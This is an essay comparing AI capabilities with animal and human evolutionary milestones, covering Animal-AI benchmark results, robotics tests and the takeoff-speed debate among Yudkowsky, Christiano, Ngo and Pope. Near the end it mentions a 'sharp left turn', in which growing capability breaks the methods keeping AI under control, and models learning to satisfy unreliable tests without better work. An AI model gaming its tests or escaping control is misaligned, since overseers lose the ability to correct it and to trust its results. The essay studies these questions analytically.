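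The designers rebuilt standard laboratory apparatus inside this arena. In a detour test, the food sits behind a barrier or in a transparent tube with openings only at the ends, so the player has to move away from the food to reach it. A radial maze has food at the end of every arm, and the player must remember which arms it has already emptied. In the hidden-object tests, food rolls out of sight behind a wall. In the delayed gratification tests, green food is within easy reach while yellow food rolls slowly down a rail, and a player that takes the green food first never gets the yellow. Some tool tests require the player to push a block to knock food loose, and others require it to drag food out of a danger zone with a U-shaped block.

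Sixty teams spent four months training AI systems for 900 tests, made up of 300 tasks in three variations each. The teams could build any practice arenas they liked, but the organisers kept the tests secret and told each team only how many it had passed. Animal psychologists take a similar precaution when they count only an animal's first encounter with a puzzle, because an animal that has practised may have memorised the moves.

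For comparison, the organisers wrote a simple program that adds up the coloured pixels on each side of its view, then steers towards food and away from danger. It has no memory and doesn't learn. The last column of the table shows the share of the gap between this program's score and 100 percent that the best entrant closed.

| Test | Animals in the studies the organisers cite | Simple program | Best entrant | Share of the distance covered |
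|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y-shaped maze | Red deer, dairy cattle | 72.5% | 88.4% | 58% |
| Radial maze | Shore fish | 7.4% | 51.9% | 48% |
| Detour | Dingoes | 0% | 31.1% | 31% |
| Working out where unseen food must be | Primates | 0% | 25.9% | 26% |
| Hidden objects | Chicks a few days old | 0% | 25.6% | 26% |
| Delayed gratification | Chimpanzees, an orangutan | 32.1% | 50.0% | 26% |
| Choosing the larger number | Primates | 41.1% | 50.0% | 15% |
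| Tool use | Great apes, crows | 0.8% | 9.5% | 9% |

The raw scores are misleading. The best entrant scored twice as high on a test for apes as on one for newly hatched chicks, but a program that only chases colours achieves most of that ape score. The competition's website, Animal-AI Olympics, lists the top ten teams' average for delayed gratification as 34 percent, about two percentage points above the colour-chasing program.

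If we take out the simple program's score, the tests fall roughly into the order expected from the waypoints, with cattle and fish at the top and tool-using apes and crows at the bottom. This is only mild support for the idea that abilities that are advanced in animals are also advanced for AI, because the choice of species is partly accidental. For example, apes can manage detours too, but the organisers happened to cite a study of dingoes.

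These scores took a lot of manual work, as the winning entrant, Trrrrr, shows. Its developer, Denys Makoviichuk, built practice arenas, trained the system, watched what it did wrong and adjusted the training. For instance, he taught it to look for ramps by giving it a small reward for moving upwards. Other teams' entrants often ignored food in the upper half of their view, presumably because all the food in their practice arenas had been on the ground.

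### Children play the same game

In *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reported during the competition that the leading entrants were scoring around 40 percent overall. They put human performance close to 100 percent. They wrote that even nematodes could solve some of the easier puzzles, but only animals such as crows and chimpanzees could solve the hardest.

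The figure for humans was too high, at least for children. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, put 40 of the tasks online, four from each of ten levels of difficulty. Children aged 6 to 10 watched a two-minute video, practised with the arrow keys and then played. The researchers gave them twice as long as the AI systems to allow for slower reactions. They excluded children and AI systems that did badly on the simplest level, and compared the remaining 52 children with 30 AI systems from the competition.

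The children earned 61 percent of the available points on average, and the AI systems earned 34 percent. The two groups did about equally well at fetching visible food and choosing between visible rewards, but the children did better when obstacles were in the way. A randomly chosen AI system would outscore a randomly chosen child about 3 percent of the time on the level with walls and ramps, and 5 percent of the time on the level with hidden objects. For tool use, it would do so 25 percent of the time, mainly because the children were bad at it too.

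Age made little difference to the children's scores. Experience with video games seemed to matter more, which suggests the scores partly measure skill with the controls. Psychologists have also misjudged what tasks with real objects require. Bending a wire into a hook, as the crow Betty did, looks easy to an adult, but Voudouris and colleagues note that children don't do it reliably without help until age 8 to 10.

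The AI systems also failed in ways that the children didn't. They became much worse at rolling up to food when the walls, floor and ceiling changed colour. Trrrrr passed one detour test but failed another in which the player and the food had swapped places. Yet it and the runner-up, ironbar, both passed the radial mazes with four and six arms, which the average child was on the borderline of passing. Overall, each of the two outscored about a fifth of the children.

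### Language models enter the arena

Language models were first tested in the arena in 2024, when Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues gave the children's 40 tasks to three leading models of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro (*A little less conversation, a little more action, please*). The models received a picture of the arena, wrote down their reasoning, and sent short commands such as "go forward 10" or "turn 90 degrees". Each model tried every task three times.

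The models completed some of the tasks on the two easiest levels and very few on the harder ones. They did not beat the ten best entrants from 2019 on any level, and the children did better than the models throughout. Showing the models a worked example with pictures made no consistent difference.

The test put the models at a disadvantage, though. A model saw nothing while carrying out a command, so one that turned halfway round could miss food at its side. Models often lined up almost correctly but missed the food, and could then need extra turns before they tried again. The researchers also limited each run to 30 sets of commands because of the cost, and the models, unlike the children, could not carry lessons over from one task to the next. Still, the children never had to be told that food might be behind them, so at least some of the difference was probably in understanding.

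A specialist system, Dreamer-v3, did no better. This reinforcement learning system had recently set the standard in the video game Minecraft. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025) trained it on one variation of each of the 300 tasks, an advantage no team had in 2019, and then gave it all 900 tests. It would have come 25th out of 64 in the 2019 competition.

Results on mazes are similar. In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman reported that rats that had learned a roundabout route to food could pick out a more direct one, evidence that they had something like a map in their heads. Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, built a version of this test for AI models. A model watched a video of a walk through a simulated environment and then had to retrace the route or find a shortcut. The score runs from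 0 to 100 and falls if the model reaches the goal by a longer path than necessary. From a first-person view, GPT-4o scored 6.6 for retracing and 6.4 for shortcuts. When asked to pick the direction of a landmark from four options, it was right 32 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing and 83 percent for people.

Newer models are better at such questions. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) found that GPT-5 did better than earlier models but often scored more than 30 percentage points below people, especially at imagining a scene from another position. In *Show, Don't Tell*, a test of spatial abilities from July 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 61 and people scored 88. The three tests use different questions, so the differences between their scores don't give a rate of progress, and none of the tests shows when AI matched a rat at finding its way.

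### Rodent bodies, simulated and real

For movement, the closest thing to an artificial rat exists only in simulation. In 2024, Diego Aldarondo and colleagues at Harvard and Google DeepMind published a "virtual rodent", a neural network that controls a realistic model of a rat's body in a physics simulator. They recorded real rats' movements and trained the network to reproduce them with the simulated body. The network's activity predicted the recorded activity of neurons in two movement areas of the rats' brains better than the rats' visible movements did.

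Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2025) later reported in *Author Correction* that a bug in their code had dropped some of the recorded nerve signals, and they reanalysed the data. The bug affected the comparison with real brains but not the question relevant here, which is whether a network can control a rat's body.

Controlling that body is hard. The simulated rat in *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze*, a 2023 study, has 67 bones, and its controller has to set 38 joint forces at every step. The study put the rat in mazes with moving goals, detours and shortcuts, and used a model of the brain's place memory to guide it. But each of these simulated rats does only what its designers trained it to do. The virtual rodent copies movements that real rats chose to make, and it has no goals of its own.

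Real four-legged robots have been around for longer. BigDog, a petrol-driven machine from Boston Dynamics, was walking over rough ground in 2005. In 2022 a team at ETH Zurich reported that its quadruped, ANYmal, had completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in about the time recommended for people. ANYmal had learned to walk in simulation, and it combined what it saw with what it felt underfoot. These machines are comparable to a mammal at walking on difficult ground, but they can't squeeze through a hole, climb a curtain or build a nest.

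### Hands and legs in October 2026

Robots are much further behind with their hands. OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a block over in its fingers in 2018, and from 2023 laboratories built models such as RT-2 and π0 that convert camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into movements. Household robots were in trials by autumn 2026, but a successful demonstration in one kitchen is weak evidence that a robot will work in another.

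A broader test came in October. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RobotWorld*, gave five general-purpose AI models, none built for robotics, control of simulated robots in 84 tasks, from plugging in a charger to reversing into a parking space. The models looked at camera images, did calculations, sent commands and then saw the result. Each had one attempt at each task.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | At least one of the five models |
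|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm or hand | 38 | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| Arm on a moving base | 20 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Legged movement and balance | 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Driving | 11 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Flying | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 84 | 16 | 13 | 21 |

Astra could close a drawer, insert a charger and stack blocks in a given order. Opus 5.5 kept a four-legged robot upright after a push and juggled with a drone. The other three models, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had four successes between them.

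The models often wrote sophisticated programs to pick out an object in an image or work out the camera's position, but then failed at simpler steps. In some attempts, the arm reached exactly the right place but dropped the object, and the model didn't detect the drop, which a monkey would notice immediately. In others, the model stopped too early because it treated the task as finished.

These scores probably overstate what robots could do in some respects and understate it in others. The simulation paused while a model was thinking, whereas a real robot could fall over in that time. Astra's median run took 31 minutes. But the models had to send their commands in batches, and balancing on legs needs constant small corrections, so the single success in 11 legged tasks partly reflects the controls. ANYmal, which had a network trained specifically for walking, hiked up a mountain four years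 earlier.

The order of difficulty therefore depends on how engineers build the system. Robots with specially trained controllers became good at walking before they became good at using their hands, while the general-purpose models in RobotWorld did better with hands than with legs.

### The traversal times

Here is the record so far, arranged by the animal that each ability suggests.

| Animal | Ability | AI system and year | Result | Still missing |
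|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insect | Sorting pictures | Image classifier, 2019 | 73%, against about 55% for bees | Learning with as little practice as a bee |
| Insect | Walking, finding the way home | Genghis, 1989; AntBot, 2019 | Worked | Finding food, surviving |
| Rodent | Going to visible food | Animal-AI entrants, 2019 | Level with children | Coping with new colours |
| Rodent | Detours | Animal-AI entrants, 2019 | 31% at best | Most variations |
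| Rodent | Shortcuts | GPT-4o, 2024 | 6.4 out of 100 | Nearly everything |
| Rodent or larger mammal | Walking on rough ground | BigDog, 2005; ANYmal, 2022 | Worked | Climbing, squeezing, digging |
| Monkey | Handling objects | GPT-6 Astra, October 2026 | 13 of 58 simulated tasks | Noticing and correcting mistakes |
| Ape or crow | Tool use | Animal-AI entrants, 2019 | 9.5% at best | Nearly everything |

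Walking is the only ability for which both the start and the end of the interval can be dated. Robots took 16 years to get from Genghis in 1989 to walking like a mammal if BigDog counts, or 33 years if only ANYmal does. The matching evolutionary interval, from our last common ancestor with insects to the split between mice and humans, is at least 415 million years. Dividing the evolutionary interval by each of these times gives a speed-up factor of about 26 million or 13 million, somewhat above Moravec's 10 million.

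The next interval, from the mouse split to the macaque split, is 58 million years, about a seventh as long. If AI kept the same proportions, monkey-like skill with the hands should have followed in two to five years. Counting from BigDog, it was due in 2007 and is almost 20 years late. Counting from ANYmal, it was due at about the end of 2026, and the household trials could count as its first signs. The forecast is therefore badly wrong or roughly right depending on which walking robot is the starting point, and the theory gives no basis for choosing between them. The comparison also switches abilities partway through, from walking to using the hands.

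The order is easier to check than the ratios. Insect-like walking came first, then mammal-like walking, and monkey-like handling has not yet been achieved. That matches evolution's order, though three abilities would match it by chance one time in six. Language does not fit the order. GPT-3 was writing fluent prose in 2020, and in 2024 much better language models were still failing at detours and shortcuts that rats can manage. By these measures, AI gained a human ability at least four years before rodent ones, whereas Moravec's factor predicts that it would reach human level eight years after mouse level.

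AI has not yet matched a mouse, a monkey or a chimpanzee across all the animal's abilities, so none of these main milestones has a date. Insects are at best a partial exception. Nobody has directly measured the remaining gap between AI and these animals, because Animal-AI takes its puzzles from animal research but its designers compared AI systems with children and left testing animals for later. Chimpanzees have searched for hidden fruit in a different virtual world, but its makers didn't test any AI systems there.

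Even if all the tests existed, the date when AI reached mouse level would depend on how much each test counted. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of surroundings, and that any way of weighing these to get a single number is arbitrary. AI passed the mouse years ago if recognising pictures and answering questions count for a lot, but it hasn't yet if a machine has to do everything a mouse does, as in the embodied Turing test. Both definitions are reasonable, and the dates they give are at least a decade apart. A forecaster's claim that AI is "at mouse level" therefore can't be tested unless the forecaster chooses a definition.

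### Late dates and neglect

Even a firm date for when AI gained an animal's abilities would be hard to interpret. In the inference from evolution, a long delay is a sign of difficulty, but an ability can also come late because nobody worked on it. There is no market for an artificial mouse, whereas companies pay for AI that writes code, answers customers or drives cars.

Animal-AI provides unusually direct evidence of this. Trrrrr, which came first in 2019, learned through Makoviichuk's adapted version of a standard training method called PPO. When Voudouris and colleagues ran PPO on the same tests for their 2025 study, it would have finished 61st, one place behind a program that moved at random. Makoviichuk had spent months designing practice arenas and trained for 70 million steps, while the 2025 team used a simple training schedule and stopped at 25 million. They said that more training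 and a better schedule would probably help, but left that to others. If a few months of one developer's work can move a method from the bottom of the table to the top, the low scores on detours and hidden objects are weak evidence of what a large laboratory could achieve on those tests.

Few people were trying to reach the next milestone for most of the six years between the competition and the rerun, so the gap doesn't represent six years of failed attempts. The language models in the 2024 test had no training in the arena, and they date from mid-2024, several generations before the models of late 2026.

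Neglect is a poor explanation for the slow progress of robot hands, however. Roboticists have worked on grasping for decades, and by 2026 many companies were spending heavily on humanoid robots built to do things with their hands. An ability that stays unreliable despite that much effort is probably hard. Slow progress in manipulation is therefore better evidence for the evolutionary view than low tool-use scores in Animal-AI, even though tool use looks closer to the biology.

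### Learning from human text

Language models also distort the record, because they learn from text written by people who could already move, see and remember places. Their training doesn't require them to gain a mouse's abilities before human ones.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues stress how odd the result is compared with biology. In people, spatial ability is usually considered a foundation for higher thinking, and losing it can be a symptom of wider mental decline. No known animal can do olympiad-level mathematics but gets lost in a simple maze. They advise against assuming that an AI system that succeeds in one field has the other abilities of a person who succeeds in it.

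In their tests, a model's spatial skill also depended on the form of the problem. They gave some tests both as pictures and as grids of typed characters. GPT-4o averaged 40 percent on the smaller-scale puzzles when given pictures and 65 percent when given text. At finding target symbols among distractors in a grid of text, it scored 99 percent, compared with 96 percent for people. Some of the text versions were easier, which explains part of the difference. But people found the text versions of the navigation tests harder, as one would expect given their reliance on sight, while the models did somewhat better on them than on the versions with first-person pictures.

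RobotWorld shows the same history. The models approached a drawer or a charger as a human engineer would, by writing image-processing code and calculating angles. Animals reached for things for hundreds of millions of years before any of them could calculate. The models learned to calculate first and used that ability to make up for the reflexes they lacked.

Robotics laboratories now start from models that have learned from human text and images, and then add physical skills. If such a robot soon matches a monkey at handling objects, the short time since robots learned to walk won't show that the step from mouse to monkey is easy, because the robot will have started with human knowledge, such as what drawers are for. A robot that learned only from its own experience would be a fairer test of whether evolution's timetable predicts the pace of AI, but few companies have any reason to build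 one when they can start from human data.

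## The step from chimpanzee to human

The human and chimpanzee lineages split 6 or 7 million years ago. This is the shortest interval in the series, but it contains the largest change in what an animal can do to the world. A few hundred thousand chimpanzees live in African forests, while 8 billion humans live almost everywhere and have visited the Moon. Whether AI is likely to make a similar jump after steady progress depends on whether the change had causes specific to evolution.

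### A small change in the brain

Yudkowsky has long argued that AI will probably make such a jump. He and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restate the case in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and humans have no extra "engineering" module. The wiring differs in some ways, and the human prefrontal cortex is more developed, but the most obvious difference is that the human brain is three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew bigger and better in small steps.

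Yudkowsky and Soares infer that intelligence has at least one threshold, a point where a little more of the same thing produces a very different result. They compare it to a nuclear chain reaction, where the physics is the same on both sides of the threshold. After 10,000 rounds of fission, the reaction shrinks to 1/22,000 of its original size if each round is 0.999 times as large as the one before, but grows 22,000-fold if each round is 1.001 times as large.

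In a written debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky also argued from genetics (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Natural selection adds genes slowly, so only a modest number can separate humans from chimpanzees. Yet humans gained physics, chemistry, metallurgy and many other abilities that their ancestors never needed. He inferred that a few changes must have brought many abilities at once, and concluded that there are places in the space of possible minds where a small change in design will "get a lump of capability out the other side". He also pointed out that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of our "brain tech" but far less than 10 percent of our effect on the world.

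### Natural selection did not favour engineers

Christiano replied to this kind of argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that chimpanzees are bad at technology because natural selection hardly favoured skill at it. Being able to design tools or pass on knowledge does little to help a chimpanzee find food, avoid leopards or get on with other chimpanzees. Simple changes might make chimpanzees far better at designing tools and passing on knowledge, but natural selection would not have favoured those changes.

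He gave two reasons why evolution might miss such a change even though intelligence eventually proved so useful. Evolution can't select for skills that will matter only to an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation, while the group gains a lot. When circumstances change, selection can start to favour a neglected skill quite suddenly, and the skill may then improve very fast.

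Dog breeding shows how a large difference in ability could arise without a breakthrough in brain design. Border collies are superb at herding sheep for a farmer and wolves are useless at it, because breeders selected for this ability and natural selection had not.

AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness all the time. Christiano thinks an AI as sophisticated overall as a chimpanzee would be more useful in an office than a chimpanzee is, because its developers would have given up other abilities to make it useful. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how technologies develop, reaches the same conclusion in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, arguing that with the right selection, a brain the size of a chimpanzee's could probably be humanlike but somewhat less capable. The group adds that if more hardware brought outsized gains, developers would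 already be using a great deal of it, so they are unlikely to reach a point just below human level with a cheap threefold increase in size still available.

Yudkowsky answered that a change in selection explains too little. Natural selection never favoured engineers in the human line either. It favoured ancestors who could chip handaxes, make water pouches and outwit one another, and the resulting brains could also design nuclear reactors. Breeding border collies to herd sheep makes them better at herding but not at chemistry. This seems to me the hardest part of the human case for Christiano to explain, because the new abilities extended so far beyond anything selected for.

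Yudkowsky conceded that it is "very plausibly true" that AI will become general in this sense while still weaker than a human. He denied only that this guarantees years of gradual progress afterwards, since the developer could then give the system 100 times as much compute.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, a reply to Christiano's essay, describes the disagreement using a landscape in which each point is a possible brain and its height is that brain's intelligence. Evolution moves through this landscape in small steps, so if intelligence rose abruptly, the landscape must contain cliffs. A search for intelligence itself follows the steepest slope, so it is more likely to reach a cliff than a search for something else. If so, the human case is weak evidence for jumps in AI, even if Christiano is right about what evolution was selecting for.

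But a rise that is fast in geological time can still be gradual from one generation to the next. With the generation lengths used earlier, the threefold growth of the human brain took at least 250,000 generations, an average of about 0.0004 percent per generation. A commenter on *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* defended Christiano by arguing that evolution began selecting for general intelligence very late and then made quick but continuous progress. If so, this history is little evidence either way about AI.

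### Why no animal has a simple language

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, examined Christiano's reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He divided the skills behind human intelligence into general ones such as memory and abstraction, social ones such as reading emotions, and cultural ones such as language, imitation and teaching. Chimpanzees are quite good at the first two kinds and very poor at the third. If a simple change could have made them much better at culture, it is hard to explain why no other animal has even started to develop language, including parrots, which can form words well.

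Ngo considered three explanations and gave each a rough probability of being the most important:

| Explanation | Ngo's probability | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture isn't very useful until an animal's other skills are near human level | 40% | A sudden rise in ability |
| Culture would be useful, but natural selection doesn't directly favour it | 45% | Christiano's gradual progress |
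| Culture is too complex for animals without those other skills | 15% | A sudden rise in ability |

For the first explanation, he cites work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately animals copy one another. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill passes through 1/(1 − *p*) individuals on average before it is lost. That is 10 at 90 percent accuracy, 20 at 95 percent and 100 at 99 percent. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore make inherited knowledge last much longer, and a brain adapted to learn that knowledge would be worth having only after this happened. Larger social groups might have a similar effect.

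The second explanation fits the fact that language needs a speaker and a listener. A mutation that helps one animal to speak is of little use if no other animal understands, and listeners risk being deceived. Ngo doubts that these obstacles are enough of an explanation, because many animals have evolved altruistic behaviour despite similar ones, often by helping relatives first, and language could have started in families too. He still gives the second explanation the highest probability, because he can imagine breeders producing chimpanzees with useful cultural skills after a few thousand years of strong selection.

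The third rests mainly on human infants, who learn language so easily that the ability looks like a sophisticated adaptation. If that ability depends on earlier improvements in general thinking, chimpanzees may have been far from evolving it.

One reader of Ngo's post replied that some skills are harder to copy than others. Catching a fish is easier to learn by watching than building a house is, so as a species gets better at copying, it will acquire lasting skills one after another. The formula gives a sharp rise for each skill, but the number of skills need not rise sharply. Another reader asked whether a monkey with a slight gift for culture would actually have more children. If not, natural selection would not have favored the gift, and the absence of animal languages is what Christiano would expect.

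These answers do weaken the case for a jump, though they leave open how much of the human advantage depended on several skills being good enough at the same time. (The earlier limit of at most one hard step since the chimpanzee split doesn't help here, because all three explanations are compatible with it.)

### Oversights by AI developers

Christiano's reply also depends on developers being better than evolution at finding simple, powerful improvements. Ngo gave only a 30 percent chance that they would continually pursue all of them. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks, now the basis of nearly all advanced AI, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of early versions. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had seen only chimpanzees would have predicted how valuable cultural learning could be.

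If compute and ideas are complements, an overlooked idea produces a bigger jump the later somebody finds it, because there is more compute to apply it to. If they are substitutes, steady growth in compute keeps progress smooth between good ideas. Ngo leaned towards thinking they are complements in modern AI.

He also worried about what he called capabilities misspecification. Developers may want useful AI, but they train it on whatever they can measure. GPT-3 learned to predict text, and OpenAI hoped it would gain useful skills as a result. If the skills that matter most are side effects of training, they could appear as abruptly as they did in humans.

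AI Impacts found some reassurance in the history of other technologies. It looked for advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress on a measure people cared about, and had verified only around five at the time. New ideas usually start out weak and then improve. But Ngo objects that few of those technologies depended as directly as AI does on a resource that was getting exponentially cheaper, and that engineers understood the details of most of them far better than anyone understands a neural network. He ended up only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff.

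### What people learn from other people

Larger brains can't explain when humans gained most of their power over the world. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. For roughly 96 percent of our species' history, people with brains about as large as ours lived by hunting and gathering. The large gain in power came in the last 0.2 percent of the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

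The cultural explanation is that humans gained most of their advantage by accumulating knowledge across generations, and that an individual human is a moderately clever ape who is unusually good at learning from others. When psychologists compare chimpanzees with small children, they find the largest gap in social learning, such as imitation, and a much smaller one in understanding physical objects. A person who grew up without language or teaching would not invent metallurgy. AI Impacts also asks whether humans owe their success to better individual brains or to groups that can share innovations.

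The brain still matters under this explanation, since chimpanzees raised by people don't learn to talk. But the explanation changes what the interval measures, because much of the gap between a chimpanzee and a modern engineer comes from thousands of years of other people's discoveries. Language models get a large share of those discoveries from their training text.

### Pope's argument that the gain happens once

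In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope developed this into a general objection to forecasting AI from human evolution. He was responding to Soares, who used "sharp left turn" to mean a sudden growth in AI's general abilities that also breaks the methods keeping it under control.

Pope compares evolution, which adjusts genes once per generation, with learning in the brain, which adjusts itself throughout life. At two adjustments a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years. In most animals, nearly all of that learning dies with the individual. If humans passed on just one part in 10,000 of it through culture, their knowledge would still grow about 100,000 times as fast as it could through genes, without any sudden improvement in the brain.

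The calculation treats an adjustment in a brain as equal to a step of evolution, which is very crude, but Pope's conclusion needs only a large difference between them. Humans made a very large gain because, before them, nearly everything that animals learned had been lost. AI developers, by contrast, put most of their compute directly into training a large model, which learns from what earlier people wrote down. They usually train each new model from scratch, but with several times as much compute as the last one, so saving the earlier training would bring only a modest gain. On this view, AI already has the benefit of culture, so it can't make the same gain again.

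Pope later put the point in terms of probability, in a long comment on a critic's post. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 20 percent chance that learning systems in general tend to make sudden jumps. How much should the human jump raise that figure? It depends on how likely the human jump was *without* any such tendency:

| Chance of the human jump without a general tendency | Belief in the tendency afterwards |
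|---|---|
| 1% | 96% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 20% |

The 20 percent is only an example, and the table assumes that the jump was certain if the tendency exists. Pope thinks the last row is correct, because culture was bound to produce a jump once it began. If so, the human case provides no evidence about AI.

### Replies to Pope

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* that a jump like the human one could well happen again. Pope himself allows that a fast takeoff could come from AI systems doing AI research or seeking out new training data for themselves. Mowshowitz finds both very similar to people working out how to teach other people, which Pope credits for the human jump. Pope replied that the similarity was low for AI research and moderate for gathering data, and that neither would suddenly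 release a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than the one before it.

Mowshowitz also asked what people would have concluded if civilisation had taken millions of years of slow, steady improvement. They would surely have counted that as evidence against a jump in AI, so the actual history must count in favour of one. The logic is sound, but only if that slower history was possible. Pope thinks it was close to impossible, so he and his critics are again disagreeing about which row is right in the first column of the table.

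Pope's account also simplifies the biology. Many animals pass on some of what they learn, by teaching or imitation, and monkeys have brain cells that respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another animal do the same. If animals could already pass on learning, something else must have made this so much more valuable in humans. It could have been language, larger groups, or the first few ideas worth copying. Unless we know which it was, it is hard to be sure that AI has already had its equivalent.

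In a comment on Pope's post, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes suggested that AI might still be missing the ability to keep learning without new data. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody gave them any new data. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, also improved for as long as it practised against itself. The language models of 2023 had no comparable ability to keep learning on their own. If developers found a way to add it, AI could still make a jump that training on human text had not already provided.

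Pope answered that this kind of learning depends on recognising good work more reliably than one can produce it. A model generates many attempts, a test picks out the better ones, and the model trains on those and tries again. The cycle works extremely well in chess, where the rules determine who won, and in mathematical proof, where a computer can check each step. It works less well for scientific theories or military strategies, because the test is unreliable and the model eventually learns to satisfy it without doing better work.

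### Predictions for the last step

These positions imply different traversal times between the chimpanzee and human waypoints, though none of them gives an exact date for either.

Yudkowsky expects the decisive part to be very short. In the 2021 debate he noted that humans went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to building AI in about 10,000 years, a very short time for evolution. He suggested that the equivalent for AI might be a month or even an hour. Moravec's speed-up factor of 10 million turns 10,000 years into about 9 hours. AI below the threshold could be impressive in some areas but might give little warning of the change.

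Christiano does not expect a stage at which AI is about as useful as a chimpanzee. He predicted "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", and expected AI's impact to take about a year to double when its output becomes comparable to that of humans. Pope gave no figure for this gap, but if progress follows compute and algorithms, the threefold difference in brain size corresponds to about a year at recent growth rates. Even these gradual views imply fast progress by ordinary standards, as Ngo remarked about Christiano's.

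### Language models from 2019 to 2026

Language models have already grown by far more than the threefold difference in size between chimpanzee and human brains. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion in 2023. That is a 1,200-fold increase, or more than six triplings. The models improved enormously, but no single tripling produced a leap like the one that brain growth seems to have produced in our ancestors. Tripling the size therefore does not produce a leap from every starting point. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that nobody knows where the thresholds are and that the models may not have reached one. That is a fair defence, but it means their view gives no estimate of how long AI will take to cross the gap until somebody finds the threshold.

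METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a better record of usefulness in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR measures how long skilled people take to do tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

| Date | Model | Length of task at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 2 seconds |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 9 seconds |
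| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 36 seconds |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | about 4 minutes |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | about 4 minutes |
| March 2025 | Best public models | about 1 hour |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.5 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models | up to 27 hours |

METR has changed its tasks, most recently to include harder ones, so neighbouring rows aren't always comparable. But the overall pattern is much closer to Christiano's prediction than to a long useless period followed by a leap. Coding assistants were weak in 2021, then became useful, and by 2026 could often do a day's work.

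The pace increased, however. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 analysis, estimates that the length of task AI could complete was growing about 3-fold a year before 2024 and about 10-fold a year by early 2026. METR's own figure in November, a doubling every 3.6 months, also equals about 10-fold a year. Even people who follow these measurements closely were too cautious. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) reports that forecasts of AI's software abilities for the year, made on 14 January, already looked much too conservative a month later.

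The choice of scale matters here too. In proportional terms, progress is spread across the whole period, but measured in hours, about 96 percent of the increase came after March 2025, in the last 20 months of a record covering nearly eight years. An employer who needed an AI that could work alone for a day would have seen almost nothing useful until, quite suddenly, one could do the job. Yudkowsky made this point in 2021, arguing that smooth progress in a technology need not produce smooth effects on the world.

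*METR Time Horizons* links the faster growth to reinforcement learning and predicts that growth will slow once that training takes up a sizeable share of compute. Much of this training resembles the cycle Pope described, in which a model makes attempts and learns from those that pass a test. It gave language models some of the independent learning that Byrnes had found missing, and this roughly doubled the exponential growth rate. That is a large effect for one change in method, but it took a couple of years and several generations of models.

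In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, Byrnes still expected a language model that kept training on its own ideas to lock in its mistakes and gradually get worse, and he doubted that the method could create knowledge in the open-ended way human mathematicians had. In autumn 2026 AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, so they can go well beyond what people have written down. But mathematics has a reliable test of whether an answer is right, and many other kinds of work don't. METR has found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it, although by November it was seeing improvement on hard-to-score tasks too. If learning without a reliable test is still to bring a jump, it would not yet appear in the software record.

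## How long AI takes to cross the human range

The human range is the span of performance between the weakest and the strongest humans at a task. Computers have already crossed it at chess, Go and several other tasks, and usually took decades. Yudkowsky's argument from similar brains, however, implies that AI at the level of an ordinary person should be very close to the level of a genius, because two human brains are even more alike than a human's and a chimpanzee's.

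### From village idiot to Einstein

Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Childhood Role Model*, describes a diagram from his lectures that marks a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein near the left-hand end of a long horizontal line. The idiot and Einstein almost touch, and the line continues far past both. Yudkowsky places them close together because they have the same brain parts and perhaps a few minor genetic differences, which he calls "engine tweaks", whereas a chimpanzee's brain design differs much more from theirs. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told him that Einstein belonged far to the right.

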